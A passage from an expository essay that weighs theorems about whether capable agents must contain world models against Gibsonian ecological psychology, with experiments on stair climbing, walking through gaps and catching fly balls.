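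The theorem shows that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Suppose one of the best regulators took two different actions in the same state, at different times, and they led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one action to the other could make the outcomes more uneven and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator was not among the best. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. That leaves a rule assigning one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system, because the rule maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. They concluded that there could no longer be any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must."

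The proof supports much less than this. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, while the theorem covers only the simplest. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call the others unnecessarily complex. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the more serious objection that the rule may assign the same action to every state. If the greenhouse's walls were thick enough to keep the plants warm in any weather with the vent shut, a vent nailed shut would be a perfect regulator, and so a "model" of the weather. Zero entropy does not guarantee success either, since a greenhouse that freezes its plants every day also achieves it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely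 to hold in real settings.

Gibson could have accepted the theorem anyway. The proof assumes that the regulator can respond to the state of the system, and concludes that its response should be a fixed function of that state. A walker who detects a ledge from the surrounding light and sits on it every time is responding in this way.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result from the 1970s. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, gives the classical version, for linear systems whose parameters do not change over time. A controller that cancels a class of disturbances completely, and still does so when the parameters differ a little from what its designer assumed, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances.

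A car's cruise control shows what this means. Let e be the shortfall from the target speed and d the deceleration that a hill causes. If the controller simply pushes in proportion to the shortfall, then, ignoring drag,

dv/dt = ke − d

and the car settles where e = d/k. With k at 0.25 per second and a hill that costs 0.5 metres per second every second, it stays 2 metres a second too slow for as long as the hill lasts. The remedy is to add a second push, proportional to the running total of past shortfalls. The total stops changing only when the shortfall is zero, so the car gets back to its target speed. That running total is the internal model. With no error coming in, it stays constant, and so does the pull of the hill. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, like a swell under a ship, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period.

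The running total is a modest representation of the hill's steepness. It varies with the steepness and controls the engine for that reason. For a few seconds after the crest it is wrong, and the car goes too fast.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version that is not limited to linear systems, and set out what it assumes:

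- The environment, the source of the disturbances, runs by itself, and the controller cannot influence it.
- The controller receives the complete state of the thing it controls.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and never leaves them.
- Once there, the controller's inner states change as though it were running on its own.

They find one further assumption hard to motivate. A controller that meets all these conditions models its environment in the sense that each state of the larger system corresponds to a state of the model, every state of the model has a counterpart in the system, and this correspondence holds as both change.

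Animals seldom satisfy these conditions. A walking animal changes its surroundings, sees only part of them and never keeps any quantity perfectly steady permanently. The principle still provides a clear example of a task that requires an internal model: cancelling a disturbance completely when only its effects reach the controller. It is less informative about a driver who sees a hill coming and presses the pedal early.

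Ruffini proposes a looser definition, under which a regulator contains a model of the world if the shortest description of the world's program gets shorter once the regulator's program is known. He counts regulation as successful when it makes the world's output more compressible, and Δ is the number of bits this saves. He then proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pairing of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits the two share. For the same Δ, sharing ten fewer bits lowers this limit by a factor of about a thousand. But the limit applies to each pairing separately, and there are infinitely many pairings, so it does not by itself show that good regulators usually share much information with their worlds. It also doesn't establish what the shared information is about.

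### Beliefs for a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues still aim to cover every good regulator, but they change what "model" means. They treat agent and environment as two coupled machines. At each time step, the agent's inner state determines an action, the environment changes in response and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's inner state. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combinations that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

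The earlier thermostat, which turns the heating on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, will do as an example, with a good set of 19 to 25 degrees, the range that Virgo and colleagues use. Suppose the room warms by one degree per tick when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. Starting with the heating on at 19 degrees, the machines go through

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

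and so on forever. These four combinations form a regulating set.

The observer can now credit the thermostat with beliefs. In each inner state, it "believes" that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state in the regulating set. When it is on, these are 19 and 20 degrees, and when it is off, 20 and 21. Its beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20, and knew that the heating was on, would expect 20 or 21 next. After a reading of 21, they would conclude that the room was at 21. The thermostat switches off at that reading and then "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21, which is vaguer but still correct. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, but not to rule out anything the evidence leaves open.

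They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The machines never leave the regulating set, so the environment's next state is always among those paired with the agent's next state.

An observer could also attribute other beliefs to the same thermostat. The largest regulating set pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25. An observer who used that set would attribute much vaguer beliefs, and nothing inside the thermostat determines which set to use. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They regard a model as part of a stance that an observer takes towards a system, though they think the patterns that make the stance possible are real.

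The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one inner state, so whatever belief an observer gives it never changes. Virgo and colleagues put a detective, whose beliefs shift with each clue, at the other extreme. Watt's governor and the housefly's steering circuit presumably fall between the two, but Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should begin by building a model. The theorem applies even to doorstops, and it cannot show that Gibson was wrong, because he never denied that an observer could attribute beliefs to an animal in this way.

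### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind require far more of the agent and obtain a much more definite model. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the state completely and can eventually get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment.

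The agent has to cope with sequential goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in the sequence, here three. Goals can also offer alternatives: do this sequence *or* that one. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. The theorem is that such an agent's policy fixes an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of

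|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper closes on a cup with probability P at each attempt, and an experimenter who wants to know P can only set the robot goals and watch its first move. The experimenter tells the robot either to press a red button and then grip the cup at most twice in five attempts, or to press a blue button and then grip it more than twice. The first press commits the robot, so a capable robot presses the button paired with the more likely result. The experimenter then repeats this with other thresholds. The robot presses blue when the threshold is low and switches to red near the median number of successes, which is close to 5P.

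If P is 0.5, the chance of at most one success in five is 19 percent, against 81 percent for more than one. At a threshold of two the chances are equal, and at three they are 81 and 19 percent. A robot with δ = 0.1 may choose the less likely result only if its chance is at least nine-tenths of the other's, so it has to press blue at one and red at three. The experimenter sees the switch at two or three and estimates P as 2/5 or 3/5, an error of 0.1. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, getting to the cup and producing the required result, and the button adds one more, so five attempts make a goal of depth 11. The formula allows an error of 0.24 at that depth, which is generous in this case. Other values look like this:

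| P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough. However, the model can be inaccurate for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could be highly capable by this standard and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

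Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. For the agents with the most experience, raising the maximum goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour alone, not whether other kinds of agents acquire one.

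A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals. A robot that has to open a door with its next action needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. If both are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, whether the chance is 1 percent or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing a policy that is optimal for every immediate goal does not narrow the possible range of any single transition probability. Deciding whether to sit on a ledge is a similar problem, so an agent could choose well among the affordances in front of it without having a world model that anyone could extract.

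### How general does the agent have to be?

Most agents have far fewer goals than the theorem requires. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an agent with a single goal reveals about its environment. Suppose the environment has S states and A actions, and an observer starts with no idea which environment it is. Being told the best action in each state gives the observer exactly S log₂ A bits of information, because there are A^S possible policies and each is optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of such an environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent that pursues one goal perfectly may reveal very little about how its environment works.

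Even agents with many goals will usually fall short of the standard. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that only an optimal policy of this kind can keep its failure rate within a fixed bound below 1 at every depth. They therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices determine the transition's probability to within an error that has two parts: one shrinks as 1/n, and the other is proportional to δ when δ is small. For other transitions, the agent's behaviour does not determine a correct model. An agent that always gets past a website's login page may be quite wrong about pages it never needs. The test also requires the true probability as an input, so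 it can check an agent's knowledge but cannot be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the buttons would always have at least half the best chance of success, and the tosses would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that observe their environment only partly, or not at all.

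An agent that cannot tell one state from another can still know how they lead to one another, because the goals have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the cup as often as it needs to, and only the first press of a button requires any knowledge of P. The robot may not find out that it has succeeded, because the goals refer to the true states of the environment and not to what the robot observes. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if goals refer to observations instead. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could then be optimal without knowing any transition probability. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The extension is correct, but it relies on goals that few animals or robots would have.

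### A model in the policy and a model in use

These results concern what an outsider could work out from an agent's choices. An astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from a tide table, but a sailor can look up high water in the same table without knowing that the moon affects the tides. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else.

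A designer could get a robot through the cup test with a short list that assigns blue to thresholds of zero and one and red to thresholds of two and above. The list contains no probability and the robot predicts nothing, yet the experimenter would recover an estimate of 0.4, well within the bound. A list for every goal would be impossibly long, since by Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a broadly capable agent plausibly has to compress what it knows into something more like a model. But that argument is about memory and learning and goes beyond the theorem, whose proof uses only about n goals for each transition, few enough for a list to cover.

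Researchers can show that an agent uses a model only by changing its inner states, and they have begun to do this with probes in trained neural networks. The mathematical results imply that there is something to find, because a policy depends on the agent's inner workings, but they do not establish what form it takes.

The experimenter also has to know what the agent is trying to do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that an agent's goal and model cannot both be recovered from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A robot that presses the red button may expect the gripper to fail, or it may prefer red. Experimenters can give a robot a goal by instructing it, but they cannot give a marsh periwinkle an either-or goal of depth 101.

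### What the theorems mean for Gibson's claims

Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem implies that if model-free learning ever produces an agent with the required range, the agent's policy will contain as much information about the consequences of actions as an accurate model would. It does not imply that model-free learning fails.

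This is a problem for the view that information in the light is enough to explain all skilled action. The light may specify how big the cup is and whether it is within reach, but it does not usually specify how often the gripper will slip in fifty attempts, and a capable robot has to choose its button before the first attempt. That knowledge has to come from experience, evolution or a designer, and something inside the agent has to carry it. Ecological psychologists can accept the theorem as a measure of how much attunement a given range of goals requires. Chemero could add that the result gives no reason to call any of this attunement a representation, and the robot with the list supports this point.

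These results leave Gibson's account of perception unaffected. The original theorem assumes that an agent receives the complete state of its environment at every step, which is more than Gibson claimed for the optic array. It does not address how the agent gets this information, so it does not support Helmholtz's inferences or Marr's sequence of sketches. The theorem requires the agent to know the consequences of its actions, which is different from having a picture of the present scene. The cleaning robot with a floor plan had such a picture but did not know what its actions would lead to. In Cifuentes's extension, an agent can reveal the consequences of its actions in states it cannot recognise.

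The theorem also doesn't show that online control requires a model, even when the control goes on for a long time. A walk to the ledge may take a hundred steps, but a walker who steers by the focus of expansion chooses each step using the light reaching the eye at that moment, and never has to compare the odds of two long sequences before setting out. The theorem applies to agents that can make such comparisons across a wide range of goals. People can do so at least some of the time, as when they decide whether to sell a house.

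## Experiments on judging what one can do

Gibson wrote that a seat has to be knee-high for the person who will use it, but he never measured the maximum height that would work. William Warren measured such a limit for stairs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, his was the first published experimental work specifically on affordances, and thousands of studies have followed. Many of them use his design, in which researchers vary one dimension of an object, find the point at which people stop judging an action to be possible, and compare that point with a measurement of the body.

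### Stairs

Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984) reported three experiments on stair climbing. A tall group and a short group judged whether they could climb steps of various heights. Warren defined the limit as the height that people called climbable half the time, according to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*. He took leg length to be standing height minus sitting height, according to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability*. The tall group accepted higher steps, but the difference disappeared when he divided each limit by leg length. Both groups put the limit at about 0.88 of leg length. By that ratio, someone with 75-centimetre legs should accept steps of up to 66 centimetres, and someone with 90-centimetre legs should accept steps of up to 79 centimetres.

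A model of the body predicted the same limit:

R = L + L₁ − L₂

L is the length of the whole leg, L₁ of the upper leg and L₂ of the lower leg. R is the height the foot reaches when a person stands on one straight leg with the other thigh pointing straight up and the shin hanging down from the knee. Warren also measured the energy people used in climbing, and found that the step height requiring the least energy predicted the height they preferred by eye. People could apparently see which stairs would be easy to climb as well as which were possible.

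If people of all sizes change their judgment at the same ratio of step height to leg length, the judgment depends on how the step fits the leg, not on its height in centimetres. Ratios matter in physics for the same reason. Flow in a pipe turns from smooth to turbulent at a critical Reynolds number, which has no units and so is the same for narrow and wide pipes. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) makes the same point about gaps, where a ratio of widths can mark the boundary by itself.

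Later results on stairs fit the leg-length model less well. In one experiment, boys of 9 and 12 and adult men judged steps from projected images, and tall and short observers gave much the same answers. Leg length alone is also inadequate for older adults, who lose strength and flexibility, so researchers have had to add terms for both.

### Gaps

In 1987 Warren and Suzanne Whang asked large and small adults to walk naturally through openings of different widths. As the openings narrowed, large people began to turn their shoulders at wider openings than small people did, but both groups began at 1.3 times their own shoulder width. In a second experiment, people only looked at the opening and said whether they could walk straight through. They viewed it with one eye from a fixed point 5 metres away, or with both eyes while walking from 7 metres to 5. Both groups judged the limit to be 1.16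 times their shoulder width, whether or not they were moving.

Somers, in *Modeling Aperture Passage Affordances in ACT-R 3D*, gives the groups' average shoulder widths as 40.4 and 48.4 centimetres, which is enough to work out what different rules would predict:

| Rule for the narrowest passable gap | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 times shoulder width | 46.9 cm | 56.1 cm |
| One limit in centimetres for everybody | 51.5 cm | 51.5 cm |
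| Shoulder width plus 6.5 cm | 46.9 cm | 54.9 cm |

People would follow the second rule if they judged gaps in centimetres and ignored their own size. (The 51.5 is halfway between the groups' limits.) The two groups would then agree about every gap, and their limits would differ only when plotted as ratios, at 1.27 and 1.06 shoulder widths. Warren and Whang found instead that the groups' limits differed in centimetres but matched when plotted as ratios.

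The third rule is much harder to exclude, since it differs from the first by little more than a centimetre. Higuchi, Seya and Imanaka, in *Rule for Scaling Shoulder Rotation Angles while Walking through Apertures*, distinguished between them by having people carry bars that made them up to 2.5 times as wide. Somers explains that a person 40 centimetres wide who starts turning at a ratio of 1.3 leaves 6 centimetres on each side. With a bar one metre long, the same ratio would leave 15 centimetres, which is more room than anybody needs. People turned less as the bar got longer, even when the ratio of gap to bar stayed the same. Their clearance also varied with the bar, so a constant margin isn't quite right either.

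This is consistent with body scaling in general but not with a universal constant. Older adults start turning at about 1.6 shoulder widths, and people who sway more leave more room. Franchak and Adolph (2014) note that researchers define critical points in very different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Warren and Whang's 1.3 is the ratio at which people change how they move, and their 1.16 is the ratio at which people change their judgment. Neither is the narrowest gap a person can squeeze through. A ratio of widths also leaves out the route. A parking space may be longer than the car and still be impossible to enter from where the car is, which is presumably why *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* treats parking as an affordance of a whole trajectory.

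### Where the scale comes from

The light from a doorway does not contain the width of the viewer's shoulders, so something has to supply the scale. Warren and Whang proposed eye height. The horizon ratio, which gives the height of a ledge in units of eye height, has a version for the width of a gap:

G/E = 2 tan β / tan α

G is the width of the gap, E is eye height, β is half the horizontal angle that the gap fills, and α is the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so 1.16 shoulder widths is about 0.29 eye heights. Someone attuned to this ratio can tell which gaps are passable without knowing any length in centimetres.

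To test this, Warren and Whang secretly raised the floor on which the gap stood. If a viewer's eyes are 160 centimetres above the real floor, a false floor 20 centimetres high puts them only 140 centimetres above the floor the viewer sees. A gap of 40.6 centimetres then gives the same ratio of gap width to eye height, 0.29, as a gap of 46.4 centimetres on the ordinary floor. As this predicts, narrower gaps looked passable. The judged limit was 0.29 of the reduced eye height, compared with 0.28 of true eye height on the ordinary floor.

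*A Waist-Mounted Interface for Mobile Viewpoint-Height Transformation Affecting Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a wearable device that changes the height from which people see as they walk. The change affected their confidence only for gaps close to the limit, where a small change of scale matters most. Few felt that their whole body had shrunk, and they did not report shorter legs. This suggests that the new viewpoint shifted their judgments without first changing their idea of their bodies.

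Flying animals cannot judge size from eye height, so they need another source of scale. Sridhar Ravi and colleagues found that bumblebees of any size turn sideways to pass through gaps narrower than about twice their wingspan. In front of a very narrow gap, a bee hovers and sways from side to side about ten times. Warren's explanation is that swaying lets the bee determine its own speed. A hovering body that rolls through a small angle ρ accelerates sideways at gρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so t seconds after starting from rest its speed is gρt. A bee that senses its roll through hairs on its neck could combine this speed with optic flow to determine the distance to each edge and the width of the gap. The derivation establishes that this information exists. Whether bees use it is still a guess, though the swaying would be hard to explain otherwise.

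### When the body changes

A fraction such as 0.29 is right only for a particular body, and wearing a backpack is enough to make it wrong. In 1987 Leonard Mark changed people's proportions by putting ten-centimetre blocks under their feet, and asked them to judge the highest seat they could sit on and the highest step they could climb. Someone whose eyes are 160 centimetres above the floor might have a highest seat of 72 centimetres, or 0.45 of eye height. The blocks raise the eyes to 170 centimetres and the highest seat to 82, but the old fraction gives 76.5, which is too low. Mark's participants misjudged at first, then improved over the session without practising either action. Standing and shifting about on the blocks seems to have been enough for them to improve.

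Other judgments improve only when the person or animal performs the action. People learn which gaps they can squeeze through by trying, and young locusts have to walk across gaps after each moult to learn how far they can now reach. For people holding an object, Gagnon et al. (2023) cite evidence that feedback about what they can do recalibrates their judgments, though which kind of feedback they need is not settled.

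In *Virtual Reality Alters Perceived Functional Body Size*, Wang, Mazalek and colleagues (2025) had 60 people sidle through gaps and also adjust gaps until they looked just passable, both in a virtual reality headset and in the ordinary world. In the headset, people needed wider gaps and also judged that they needed wider ones, even though they had a life-sized avatar in a world built to real scale. The ratio of judged limit to actual limit rose as well, so their judgments changed more than their performance did. The University of Toronto's *Larger than life* (2026) reports that the effect continued after people took the headset off. A distorted image in the headset cannot explain this aftereffect, so something in the people had changed, although it might have been only a calibration.

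Experiments that alter the avatar's size have had mixed results. When researchers gave 20 people narrow, normal or wide virtual shoulders, the narrow ones made people think their own shoulders were narrower, but the wide ones did not make people think theirs were wider. *Internalized Body Size Stigma Hinders Adaptation of a Different Body* compared avatars 20 percent smaller than the person, 20 percent larger and the same size, and found that people who had absorbed negative attitudes to body size adapted less well. An influence of attitudes on judged gaps is hard to reconcile with a theory in which light alone supplies the information for perception, unless the attitudes affected only what people were willing to report. Researchers who study avatars mostly assume that the person's representation of their body changes. *Effect of unilaterally manipulating the step length of an embodied avatar*,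 for example, describes people incorporating a third arm into their body representation.

### Fly balls

For stairs and gaps, researchers could identify a pattern in the light from which a person could judge whether the action was possible. Catching is harder to explain this way because whether a ball is catchable depends on how fast the fielder can run. Let α be the angle of the ball above eye level. A fielder who runs so that tan α rises at a constant rate will reach the ball in time, and many researchers think this is how fielders control their running. Any change in this rate is called optical acceleration, and it shows that the fielder needs to change speed.

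Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, asked whether fielders could use the same variable, optical acceleration, to judge that a ball is out of reach. They could do so only when already running at top speed. If optical acceleration is still not zero at that point, they cannot speed up any further and will miss the ball. At lower speeds the variable is uninformative, because it contains no information about distance. A ball one metre up and one metre away appears at the same 45-degree angle as a ball ten metres up and ten metres away, yet the fielder may have time to reach only one of them.

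So if fielders relied on optical acceleration, they should give up on a ball only when running at top speed. Six people with long experience of ball sports, but not baseball, tried to catch tennis balls from a machine hidden behind a screen, and called "no" as soon as they thought a ball uncatchable. In the 218 trials with a usable "no", they were running at an average of 46 percent of their top speed when they called, and some were standing still. In all but two of these trials, they never passed 90 percent of top speed before calling. Nobody caught a ball after calling "no".

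Those results rule out optical acceleration as the basis of the judgment but do not show what the basis is. Postma and colleagues assumed that the calls were accurate. They could not check, because a fielder who gives up never finds out whether the ball could have been caught. They intend to look for another optical variable in the moments before each call. A representationalist would suggest that fielders estimate where the ball will land and compare the distance with what they know of their own running. On some balls that flew overhead, people called "no" while still running forwards. Any such estimate must therefore have started out badly wrong, but it could have improved by the time they called.

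### Using the wrong variable

People often rely on a pattern that goes with a property only some of the time. The electric fish that misjudges a metal sphere makes a similar mistake, but the fish has little reason to improve. Judging which of two colliding balls is heavier is a well-studied human case. Conservation of momentum gives

m_A / m_B = (change in B's velocity) / (change in A's velocity),

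ignoring signs, so the visible motion specifies the ratio of the masses. Novices tend to use something simpler, such as the rule that the ball moving faster after the collision is the lighter one. Suppose A arrives at 3 metres a second, hits B, which is at rest, and bounces back at 1 metre a second while B moves off at 2. By the simple rule B is lighter. But A's velocity has changed by 4 and B's by 2, so B is twice as heavy.

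When David Jacobs, Claire Michaels and Sverker Runeson gave observers feedback on such judgments, many of them shifted towards more reliable variables. Ecological psychologists distinguish this shift from calibration, in which a person keeps using the same variable and changes only its scale. Gibson called the shift to a better variable the education of attention. On his account, learners come to detect more of what is already in the light, without adding knowledge to it.

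This makes the theory more realistic, but if perceivers may use patterns that do not specify a property, success at a task is no evidence that they have found the one that does. Specification is also no longer a general description of how people perceive, but a result that practice may or may not produce. A Bayesian would say that novices rely on a cue that is usually good enough and give it less weight when it fails. The learning data alone don't favour either account.

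### The same ratios from a stored body

A person could also produce Warren and Whang's results by estimating the gap, remembering the width of their own shoulders and comparing the two. Somers built such a model in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thinking, and ran it on a simulated robot. The robot first turned its shoulders to different angles and stored its width in each posture. When it came to a gap, it retrieved a stored width and searched the scene for a large enough opening. At normal walking speed, its average shoulder rotations correlated with those of Warren and Whang's small and large groups at 0.98 and 0.91. Somers had tuned the allowance added to the robot's width, and the robot turned less at higher speeds, where people turn more. Even so, the model shows that a representation of one's own body would produce a ratio shared by small and large people.

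Somers also argues that judging whether one could get through sideways depends on the width the body would have if turned, so a ratio based on its present width cannot be enough. That is right, although, as Somers allows, a learned association between a certain ratio and turning would make up for this.

Even the false floor does not distinguish between the two theories. Suppose the same viewer, with eyes at 160 centimetres and standing 5 metres from the gap, works by inference and believes that the floor is level. From the reduced angle, the viewer infers that the gap is 5.7 metres away, and so that a 40.6-centimetre opening is 46.4 centimetres wide. The judged limit therefore moves exactly as the horizon ratio predicts.

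These experiments establish that people perceive steps and gaps in proportion to what their own bodies can do, and that changing the light changes those judgments predictably. They cannot establish that no representation lies between the light and the judgment. The ecological account itself seems to need a small one. Whatever fixes the fraction at 0.29 persists in the viewer, guides judgment because it matches the viewer's build, and is wrong as soon as the viewer puts on a backpack. By the definition used here, that makes it a representation of the body, though a minimal one that neither describes the scene nor predicts anything. The experiments could not reveal whether people also keep a record of the gap, because the gap was in view whenever anyone had to judge it.

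## Experiments on guiding movement

A person running to catch a ball has to act on a scene that keeps changing, so an experimenter can bend the ball's flight, blur the ball or hide it halfway through, and see how the running changes. The best-studied case is the outfielder problem, which is how a baseball player standing far from the batter reaches the place where a high ball comes down at the same time as the ball.

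According to *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, the initial hypothesis was that outfielders perceive the ball's starting direction, speed and angle, use these to predict its flight in an internal simulation, and run to where the simulation ends. This would be model-based control. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found a way to catch the ball without knowing where it will land.

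### Chapman's result

Suppose a ball leaves the bat at eye level with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and meets no air resistance. A fielder stands where it will come down.

1. After t seconds the ball's height above eye level is ut − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.
2. It returns to eye level after T = 2u/g seconds, so the height can also be written as gt(T − t)/2.
3. Its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t).
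4. The tangent of its elevation angle α is height divided by distance. The T − t cancels, leaving

tan α = gt/(2v).

The tangent rises in proportion to time, so its acceleration is zero. At 20 metres a second it rises by about 0.245 every second. If the fielder stands anywhere else along the line of flight, T − t no longer cancels. For a ball that stays up for 4 seconds and lands 80 metres from the bat, tan α goes like this:

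| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |

When the rise slows down (negative optical acceleration), the ball will drop in front of the fielder, who should run forwards. When the rise speeds up, the ball will go overhead and the fielder should run back. The rule also works while the fielder is running, because only the speed at which ball and fielder approach each other matters. A fielder who starts 10 metres too far back and runs in at a steady 2.5 metres a second sees the tangent climb by 0.218 every second and meets the ball as it lands. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration therefore reaches the right place without estimating speed, flight time or landing point.

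Chapman's result is a good example of specification in Gibson's sense. A steady rise specifies that the fielder's present running will succeed, because geometry fixes the relation. The result assumes that the ball follows a parabola, but air resistance and spin make real fly balls deviate from one. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite evidence that fielders still cancel optical acceleration when chasing pop-ups, some of which follow paths far from parabolic.

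Players also know surprisingly little about how balls fly. Aguado and López-Moliner (2021), in *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, describe a study in which expert players judged when an approaching ball reached its highest point. In a 4-second flight, the ball peaks halfway through, but the players placed the peak about a third of a second before the end. The elevation angle of a ball coming straight at someone keeps rising until the end, so the players were apparently reporting when the ball was highest in their field of view. An accurate internal simulation of the flight would have included the true peak, but the error is only weak evidence against such a model, because the brain may well use knowledge that a person cannot report.

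### A ball that changes course

Chapman's rule covers only running forwards and back. For balls that land to one side, some researchers proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line, its vertical and horizontal angles changing in proportion. Others kept Chapman's rule for depth and added a separate rule for sideways movement, holding the direction of the ball constant. On ordinary fly balls, both proposals and trajectory prediction lead to successful catches along similar paths, so watching such catches cannot show which one fielders use.

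In 2009 Fink, Foo and Warren published a virtual reality test of how people catch fly balls, using flight paths that no batted ball could follow. The Brown Daily Herald's *brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010) reports that eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays. Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) describes them running freely in a space 40 feet square while the computer tracked their heads and gloves. On some trials the computer altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. If players were running to a place computed from the start of the flight, this should not have changed how they ran. Players keeping the ball's image on a straight line should have changed their sideways running too, since that rule links it to their running forwards or back. Instead, the players ran forwards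 or back as they would to cancel optical acceleration. Warren told Brown University (2010) that the finding goes against popular theories that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

That conclusion is too broad. The experiment rules out a fielder who predicts once and then ignores the ball. But Aguado and López-Moliner object that a sensible fielder who predicted would keep revising the prediction, and so would also change course when the ball did.

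The same objection applies to studies of where fielders look, because someone who revises a prediction also has reason to keep watching the ball. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, fitted ten women with mobile eye trackers and fired tennis balls towards them from 20 metres away. On successful catches, the eight with usable data kept their gaze on the ball 95.5 percent of the time, even when they ran close to top speed. They spent hardly any of the remaining time looking steadily at something else. Fielders who needed to see only the start of the flight could have looked away, as Willie Mays did in a famous catch in 1954, when he turned his back on the ball and ran. The researchers take the result to favour continuous visual control, but grant that it does not rule out prediction.

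### Catching under a different gravity

An experimenter who wants to distinguish Chapman's cancellation rule from a continually revised prediction needs a situation in which the two lead to different errors. Only the prediction uses the value of g, and a fielder who has spent a lifetime on Earth might assume the usual value.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model of such a fielder. At the start of the flight it estimates the time remaining as

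T = 2sγ̇/(gθ),

where s is the ball's diameter, θ the angle it fills in the visual field and γ̇ the rate at which its elevation angle is growing. The formula is easier to follow in steps. The ratio s/θ gives the distance to the ball, multiplying by γ̇ gives its upward speed, and twice the upward speed divided by g is the flight time. A football 22 centimetres across fills 0.0055 radians at a distance of 40 metres. If its elevation grows by 0.43 radians a second, it is rising at 17.2 metres a second and will be back at eye level in 3.5 seconds. Further formulas give the landing place, and the simulated fielder runs at the speed needed to get there in time. It recalculates everything from current optical variables as it runs, so it differs from Fink and colleagues' trajectory predictor. What it adds to the light is a value for gravity and a value for the size of the ball.

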